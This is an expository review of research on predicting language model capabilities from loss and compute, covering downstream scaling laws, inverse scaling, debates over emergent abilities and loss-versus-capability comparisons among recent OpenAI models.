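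The best-known of the forecasts that established this line of work predicted task performance directly from compute, without first predicting loss. Besides forecasting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI forecast the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. For each problem, OpenAI took the negative logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that work. The average of these values over the problems fell as an approximate power law in compute. This average has the same form as loss, with problems in place of tokens, which may be why it fell so smoothly. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI extrapolated the curve from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were very accurate for one group of problems and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

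This was narrower than forecasting GPT-4's coding ability. An average of logarithms doesn't determine the ordinary score. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average as one that solves the first every time and the second a quarter of the time, but their scores are 50% and 62.5%. OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest problems. It could only use problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it needed a pass rate to extrapolate. This excludes problems that small models never solve, which are the ones someone worried about dangerous abilities would most want forecast.

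Meta used the two-step method to predict how its largest Llama 3 model would score on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The small models took at most 10^22 operations to train, and the large one took 3.8 × 10^25. The forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta fitted the S-curve partly to its Llama 2 models, so only the loss forecast had to extrapolate all the way from the small models to the large one.

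Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on more benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. They used these to predict the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same mix of text. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the predictions were off by about two points or less. On ARC-Challenge they were off by 10 and 11 points, because the loss forecast was too high. They predicted about 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored about 62%.

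Fluctuations in a small model's task loss gave some warning of this. The errors in predicting accuracy tended to be larger where that loss varied more between saved copies near the end of training, with a correlation of 0.82. Small tests, such as OpenBookQA with its 500 questions, were also a problem.

Bhagia and colleagues' most relevant result for the task assumption comes from replacing task loss with ordinary loss on web text. The average error was 2.2 points for the smaller target and 3.2 for the larger, compared with 3.6 and 4.2 for task loss. They still recommend task loss as a general rule because web-text loss did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions. Even so, the result connects plain prediction loss to test scores fairly directly, at least for models with one design and one mix of text.

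Scores on the same questions were much harder to forecast in a different format. In these experiments, the model's answer was whichever option had the lowest loss as a continuation of the question. Exams for language models often list the options and ask for a letter instead. Small models do no better than chance in this format, while a larger model's accuracy jumps partway through training. To predict MMLU scores in this format, Bhagia and colleagues needed data from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training run and the first quarter of the other model's.

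### Why wrong answers matter

Task loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a four-option question. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts more than 0.4 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

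They measured how much this matters with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with their training compute. When the result was the log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge had a correlation above 0.75. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, just 40% did. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

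Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't have to cancel out, even over a thousand questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only when one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, presumably because they are better at recognizing what an answer should look like. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

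Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by using a loss that also takes the wrong answers into account. This made accuracy easier to predict from loss, but the new loss differed so little between weak and strong models that small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in the predicted score. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, the loss was 0.69 for a model that was guessing and 0.65 for one that got 83% right. On MMLU, the overall prediction error grew from less than 1 point to 9 or 10.

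This problem is specific to multiple-choice tests. An AI that writes a program or plans an experiment doesn't choose from four listed options, so the irregular scores on these benchmarks may partly reflect how researchers test models rather than how the models' abilities grow.

### How often scores follow a regular trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that had related task performance to loss. They counted a task as regular if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were regular. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply. They sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves, without a numerical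 cutoff.

The 39% figure doesn't measure how many tasks improve with scale, or how many a better method could predict. A task whose scores follow an S-curve counts as irregular here, even though the two-step method predicts that shape. Some flat curves may also result from comparing models that are too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but a group with a wider range of losses did.

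Lourie and colleagues' other results are harder to explain away. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different collections of web text seemed to follow the same trend when loss was measured on web text. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, one collection looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch from web text to code reversed which collection looked better. This makes it harder to infer general ability from OpenAI's loss curve, since OpenAI measured loss only on code.

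Details of the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer options and somewhat different models. One version of another benchmark had the wrong answer key. Lourie and colleagues say that downstream scaling is unreliable under current practice, but that better measurement might fix this. They compare it to training neural networks, which was once notoriously difficult and became routine.

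Averaging over many tasks also makes performance easier to predict. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, were moderately predictable from compute. Individual tasks were less predictable, though a forecast still beat chance and a simple average. Forecasts of overall scores are good enough for judging whether models will improve in general, but Dung's argument depends on particular abilities. An average over dozens of tasks can rise steadily while skill at hacking stays flat or rises sharply.

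### A few shared capabilities

How much this matters depends on how closely abilities are connected. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on eight common benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. They used principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying factors that account for most of the variation in many measurements. The main factor, general ability, explained nearly 80% of the differences between models, and the top three factors together explained about 97%. The second factor emphasized reasoning, including mathematics and code, and the third emphasized programming.

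Their forecasts used two relationships:

S = θ · log(C) + ν

logit(E) = β · S + α

S is a model's position on the three factors, and C is its training compute. Each family of models has its own constants θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. E is the error rate on a new task, and β and α are constants for that task. The logit function maps the range from 0 to 1 onto all real numbers, so a straight line in S becomes an S-curve in the score. Because families differ only in θ and ν, a forecaster can fit a task's curve to dozens of models from different companies, instead of the three to five in a typical family.

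Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones, including on several tasks where abilities had seemed to appear abruptly. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on two benchmarks that test models as agents, which have to take actions over many rounds. Programming skill was an important predictor. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions for the seemingly abrupt tasks held up, which is stronger evidence than a fit to models that were already out.

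But these forecasts start from benchmark scores, not loss. They show that a model that is good at some tests will probably be good at others. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet still requires knowing its family's θ and ν, and a change in training methods can alter both. The three factors also come from tests of abilities such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and code. The tests didn't cover persuasion or military strategy, so whether those depend on the same factors is an open question for the reach assumption.

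### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, asked for tasks on which models perform worse as they get larger and their loss falls. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11, after testing them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. None of the 11 was strong enough for the higher prizes. The tasks were easy for people. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models more often corrected the mistake.

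This failure follows naturally from training on prediction. In ordinary text, the correct spelling is much more probable than the typo, and a model that has learned this well can have trouble ignoring it when the instructions require something else. McKenzie and colleagues found three other likely causes: models imitated bad reasoning in their training data, did an easier task that resembled the real one, or were misled by examples in the prompt. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model had to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the examples, every good bet happened to win and every bad one lost, so a model could learn to judge by the outcome and then get the last question wrong.

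Most of these trends didn't last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the same 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. Their tentative explanation is that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models do the easier one instead, and large models can ignore it. A single worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline on the four tasks where it had persisted. GPT-4 later did well on Hindsight Neglect, where earlier models had got worse with size.

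A forecaster who had extended the contest's downward curves would have been wrong about most of the tasks. That supports the task assumption, but it also shows that extrapolation is risky, because rising curves can turn down too. On one of McKenzie and colleagues' tasks, which tested whether models resist instructions hidden in the input, models first improved with scale and then got worse. A recovery also doesn't guarantee a good score. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, or close to chance.

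### When prediction works

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if developers change the model's size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. So a company deciding between two designs can train both on the same text and learn a lot from their losses. OpenAI, however, has almost certainly changed its training data many times since GPT-3.5, and the models on its published loss curve also differ in post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. A fall of 0.1 on OpenAI's curve therefore can't be converted into points on a benchmark.

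If the data does change, a forecaster needs more than one loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) varies the training text to find the best mix, and it needed losses on over 200 separate sets of text to fit benchmark scores accurately. This fits the rare-token example, since each set covers fewer kinds of text and its average loss therefore hides less.

The small models must also show some sign of the ability, because if they all score at chance, there is no trend in accuracy to extrapolate, even if the loss is predictable. Large tests and a wide range of model sizes make a trend easier to see. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an alternative to the usual two-step fit, based on the statistics of human exams, which estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each person.

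More flexible methods can reduce the errors further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for ordinary S-curves. Such low averages are compatible with the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues found, because a forecaster who predicts no change will be nearly right on a task with no trend. A low average error therefore doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the large improvements.

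Most of this evidence comes from fairly easy tests. GPT-4 scored about 95% on HellaSwag and 96% on ARC-Challenge in 2023, so neither is much use for measuring today's best models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tested the earlier methods on harder reasoning benchmarks, such as graduate-level science questions and olympiad programming problems.

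## Abilities that appear abruptly with scale

Scores are hardest to forecast when every model so far has scored at chance. In the early 2020s, researchers collected dozens of tasks on which one model after another seemed to be guessing, and then a larger one clearly wasn't. They called the abilities behind these jumps emergent. Someone who uses that word may be making any of three claims:

- *Discontinuous*: performance jumps within a small increase in scale.
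- *Unpredicted*: nobody forecast the ability before it appeared.
- *Unpredictable*: nobody could have forecast it from the evidence available at the time.

An abrupt change can be predictable. A total solar eclipse darkens the sky within minutes, but astronomers know the date centuries ahead. An ability can also improve smoothly for years without anyone having forecast it, perhaps because nobody tried.

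### The first examples

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most later research uses: an ability is emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. That rules out one way of forecasting, though not every way. These are some of their examples:

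| Ability | Where it appeared | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving math word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
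| Beating chance on Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. PaLM, which Google trained with about five times as much compute as Chinchilla and without the suggested changes to architecture or objective, did better than chance. This ability was not predicted, and the experts had expected too little from scale.

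The abilities in the table can appear at smaller scales in other models. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, possibly because its training data was better. Training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion.

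Data like these also can't establish a discontinuity. The two GPT-3 models in the table differ by a factor of 13 in compute, so an ability that grew steadily between them would still look like a jump on the chart.

### The choice of metric

Suppose a model has to write a 20-token answer and gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability p^20.

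| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens in an average answer | Wholly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

Over the first four rows, the loss and the number of wrong tokens both roughly halve from each row to the next. A power law would produce this pattern if each model were larger than the last by the same factor. But the share of completely correct answers stays near zero for two rows and then rises sharply.

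Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps result from the researcher's choice of metric, which makes a smooth improvement in the model's accuracy on each token look abrupt.

They tested this by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, performance on the longer answers jumped with scale. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. They also created more test questions, because a small test can miss a weak ability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

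Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, for which Wei had labeled emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. That figure means little if most BIG-Bench tasks use these metrics anyway. For a more direct test, they used the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. LaMDA's scores had jumped on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when they regraded those tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth.

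They also produced jumps deliberately by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly for certain cutoffs. This shows that a metric can cause a jump, but not that metrics caused the jumps in language models. Chance may also have caused a few of those. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 metrics and 10 families of models makes nearly 90,000 combinations where a sudden rise could appear.

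Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the right answer was falling with scale even among small models whose scores were still close to random. They pointed out that this didn't explain the jumps or let anyone predict the scale at which they would occur.

### What a smooth measure can and can't do

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper implied that language models can't have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage existed only because of the programmers' choice of metric. Their experiments support the paper's more limited claim.

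Even when a smooth quantity lies behind a sudden jump in ability, the jump will still surprise anyone who didn't measure that quantity beforehand. Measuring it requires thinking of the task, writing down the right answers, and recording how much probability small models assign to them. Nobody will have done this for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

The forecaster must also know how the smooth quantity relates to success. In the 20-token example, if accuracy per token is 93% instead of the expected 90%, the model will get about twice as many answers right as expected, 23% instead of 12%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. If one error makes others more likely, the errors are concentrated in fewer answers, and more answers are entirely correct. In the extreme case, where every wrong answer is wrong at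 every token, a model with 80% accuracy per token gets 80% of its answers right, while the formula predicts 1%. The two-step forecasts described earlier deal with this by estimating the relationship from data, but they need small models that sometimes succeed.

For many tasks, people care about complete success. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, and a proof with one false step is invalid. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about policy, where the measure that matters may be all-or-nothing. A count of wrong tokens can help forecast when a model will break into a computer, even though only a successful break-in matters to the computer's owner.

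The metric objection is a strong argument against the claim that abilities appear discontinuously. It shows that some of them might have been predictable, although nobody predicted them.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some jumps remain after a change of metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text. They compared each model's pretraining loss with its scores on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

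On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure, and found the same threshold.

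The Brier score, in contrast, was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues object that it can improve without any progress on the task. For example, a model that answers four-option questions by giving 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that gives every option 25% gets a better (lower) score of 0.75, though neither model picks the right answer more often than chance. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in LaMDA could therefore come from models becoming less overconfident.

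Du and colleagues found that the rise in scores starts abruptly when the loss falls below 2.2 but is gradual from then on. All four benchmarks share this threshold, but this is less striking given that they amount to two kinds of task in two languages. The metric objection still applies to the word problems, because Du and colleagues scored only exact answers.

Du and colleagues think the exams were slower to improve than a reading test called RACE because the exams are harder. Another possible explanation is that models learn to answer in the required format at a loss of 2.2, which can also produce a jump. But RACE has a similar format, and scores on it improved from the start.

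Once researchers know such a threshold, they can predict when the next model trained on the same text will cross it. But they can't predict the first crossing from earlier scores, which stay flat at chance. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to one collection of text, one tokenizer and one architecture, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures, which are all below 1.

### Luck in training

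A developer usually trains only one large model of each size, so nobody sees how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Runs can differ because of the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

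In one experiment, 200 models at each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

A developer who trains only one model at each size can easily misjudge the size at which an ability first appears. Suppose a training run has a 20% chance of producing the ability at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the third. About a third of the time, the developer will see two failures followed by a success and may conclude that the ability starts at the third size, even though another run at the first size could have produced it.

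Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in language models. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took a finished model with half a billion parameters, randomized the weights in its last layers, and retrained it on news mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, nearly every model failed to give valid answers. At 10%, some still failed, while others scored at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored at least that well. A model three times as large did so reliably at 10%.

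Zhao and colleagues saw the same thing with English grammar. To turn "the dog that can swim has barked" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "has", to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "can" instead. They trained models on sentences that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules gave different results. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, but a few applied the wrong one every time.

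The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the task instead of accuracy, so they weren't an artifact of measuring accuracy. The models' ordinary training loss didn't form clusters. Two training runs can therefore have nearly the same training loss even though only one produces a model that can do a particular task.

If this is also true of large models, both sides of the dispute about discontinuity are partly right, because an individual model either has the ability or lacks it, while the probability of getting it rises smoothly with scale. Even a perfect forecast would then be a probability, and a developer would have to train many models to check it. It isn't clear how far the result applies to frontier models. The addition models were tiny, the language models were partly retrained copies of one original, and the split on MMLU was partly about giving valid answers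 rather than knowing the right ones. Larger models also succeeded more consistently, so luck may matter mainly for abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn, though those are the ones a forecaster most wants to know about.

### Discrete skills and learning from examples

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggest how loss could fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. They suppose that predicting text involves many separate skills, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

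Suppose that skills are numbered from most to least frequent, that skill k matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k², and that lacking any skill adds the same amount of loss to each token that needs it. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to 1/n. Doubling the number of skills halves this loss, so it follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each skill abruptly. Skill 1,000 removes only about 0.1% of what is left, too little to see on a loss curve. But a task that needs skills 10, 300 and 1,000 is impossible until the model learns skill 1,000.

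On this account, abilities really are discontinuous, and predicting them requires knowing which skills a task needs and how often each one is useful in the training text. Researchers can know this for artificial tasks they design themselves, but nobody knows it for tasks such as finding a security hole or proving a theorem. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who offer a quite different explanation, call this one "very interesting" and say it needs more study. The two explanations are compatible, since some jumps could come from skills and others from metrics.

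Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that many supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, together with the model's memory and its knowledge of language. In-context learning is also called few-shot learning, and most of Wei and colleagues' tests gave the models examples to learn from. If Lu and colleagues are right, what looked like dozens of separate jumps could be largely one jump, in the ability to use examples.

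This would make forecasting easier, because researchers would need to follow one general ability instead of hundreds of specific ones. But it wouldn't remove the problem, because in-context learning itself has to appear at some point, and a model that can learn new tasks from examples can do things nobody has tested. Explaining where an ability comes from also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

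### Early warning by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear by using only models that didn't have it yet. They described performance on a task with a line that is flat at first and then bends upward:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is how steeply the score rises once it starts to. The goal was to predict E, the loss at which the ability appears.

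They used saved copies of an open model, OpenLLaMA, from different points in its training. They then fine-tuned these copies, which means that they trained them further on examples of the task itself. Fine-tuned models got above chance at a higher pretraining loss, so weaker models could do the task, and more examples moved the bend further:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants fitted to the results. Extending this curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt gave an estimate of when a model would be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

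They tried this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The predicted E was within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four, and often much closer. In some cases, they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. If a developer triples its compute every year, this gives it about 15 months of warning, or less if its methods are improving too.

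An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in compute. By the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, lowering the loss by that much would take about five times as much compute for a model with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, and more than ten times as much for Chinchilla. So the largest errors that Snell and colleagues allow for could cancel the whole fourfold lead.

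Snell and colleagues also tested the method on abilities they knew had appeared. A real warning would have to be about a task that every existing model fails, and the forecaster would need solved examples of that task, often a few hundred. These are easy to find for school mathematics, and Snell and colleagues had some success with a difficult set of programming problems too. They are much harder to find for a months-long research project, and the method can't warn of an ability nobody has thought of.

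Whether an ability counts as emergent depends on how hard researchers look for it in smaller models. A smaller model can score at chance on a task when prompted but above chance after some fine-tuning. In that case, saying that smaller models lack the ability means only that nobody has brought it out yet.

### What emergence should mean

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) argue that this debate, which is mostly about the shape of curves, misses what "emergence" means in physics and biology. As Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) summarize their view in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a system has an emergent property if it reorganizes so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict its behavior. For example, temperature and pressure predict how a gas will behave, so nobody needs to follow the individual molecules.

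Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell therefore want evidence about what happens inside a model. They list five possible signs, and a system need not show all of them:

- scaling leads to a new and simpler description of the system
- the system goes through something like a phase transition, as when water freezes
- it compresses its internal representations and makes use of the compressed form
- it discovers new basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, from which it builds the rest
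- it generalizes across tasks of very different kinds

They hold language models to a high standard because these models train on an enormous amount of human knowledge. A model that adds correctly may have seen many worked sums, whereas molecules form a gas without any instruction. A higher score on an arithmetic test doesn't show whether the model has stored many answers or found a compact procedure for carrying digits. To find out, researchers would have to locate the procedure inside the network and check that changing it changes the answers. Berti and colleagues write that most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalog have not been tested this way.

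A jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense, because a compact procedure could form gradually and visibly, and the metric alone could produce a sudden rise. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's definition is better for understanding what models are. A forecaster may still care more about scores, because a model could break into a bank by recombining memorized tricks, without any compact procedure. The definition might also help forecasters if researchers could detect a procedure forming inside a model before it was reliable enough to raise the score.

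### The mathematics results of 2026

In 2026, AI models began to settle well-known open questions in mathematics. In May, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

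Pachocki connects results like this with a point on OpenAI's loss curve. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes his post as saying that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The chart that Aubard describes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) does not name the model. The 0.76 figure may not be a threshold like the one that Du and colleagues found at 2.2.

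Nobody seems to have predicted the link between this ability and this loss. OpenAI identified the number after the results came in, and Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the curve applies here.

Whether the ability was discontinuous is much less clear, because "groundbreaking results" is an all-or-nothing metric. A result counts only if it is new, important and completely correct. Suppose that a proof takes 200 steps, that a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and that errors are independent. A single attempt then succeeds about once in 28,000 tries. At 97% per step, it succeeds about once in 440. If the developer makes 1,000 attempts and can recognize a correct proof, the chance of getting at least one rises from about 3% to about 90%. From outside, an improvement of two percentage points per step would look like the sudden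 appearance of an ability to do research mathematics.

Real proofs don't divide so neatly into steps, and a model can go back and correct its mistakes. But the example shows that a burst of discoveries can happen while the underlying progress is smooth. It also shows that when the burst comes depends on how many attempts a company pays for, which doesn't affect pretraining loss.

To establish a threshold in loss, researchers would need models with a loss just above 0.76 that failed after the same post-training and number of attempts. OpenAI's models don't provide this comparison, because post-training changed along with the loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's progress during the plateau from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models can evidently gain a great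 deal of ability without a fall in loss, and some of the mathematical ability may have come the same way. Pachocki's measure also doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning at length, because such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

An experiment could separate the effect of lower loss from that of better post-training. OpenAI could give an older base model, with a loss of around 0.9, the newest post-training and the same computing budget for attempts, and give the 0.76 model the post-training of 2024. If only the newer base model proved new theorems, whichever post-training it received, lower loss would explain most of the new ability. If both base models succeeded with the new methods, 0.76 would just be the loss OpenAI's pretraining had reached when its other methods became good enough. Both may also be necessary, if the new post-training works only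 on a model with low loss.

The results also don't show that the ability was unpredictable. Someone who had tracked how often successive models completed shorter proofs, and who knew how many attempts OpenAI would make, might have come close to predicting it, but outsiders mostly didn't have that data.

Pachocki forecasts further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The model would then assign the right token a probability of about 50% on average, up from 47% at 0.76. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate for 2026, OpenAI would reduce the loss that much in about five or six months. Pachocki doesn't specify which capabilities he expects, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm his forecast.

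## Why models with equal loss differ in capability

Some models of the last few years have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but was clearly less capable. Forecasters therefore can't derive one stable relationship between loss and capability from these models and use it to turn any forecast of loss into a forecast of capability. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 assumes such a relationship, in which each level of loss comes with its own level of capability.

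### One scale for capability

Comparing loss with capability requires a single number for capability. An average of benchmark scores would be misleading because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would look strong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead uses a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who sit different exams.

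Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect. (WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.)

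| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together from benchmark scores, without using model size, compute or release date. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten more points multiply the odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, but they don't correspond to any fixed amount of hacking or research ability.

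The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train models for particular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than others.

According to notes titled *Epoch AI* on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website, Anthropic's own version covers about 300 models, mostly using Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the public and internal data, so its scores aren't comparable with the public scores.

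### Equal losses, unequal scores

In his December 2026 post, Kaplan set the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models beside their scores on Anthropic's index. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
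| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
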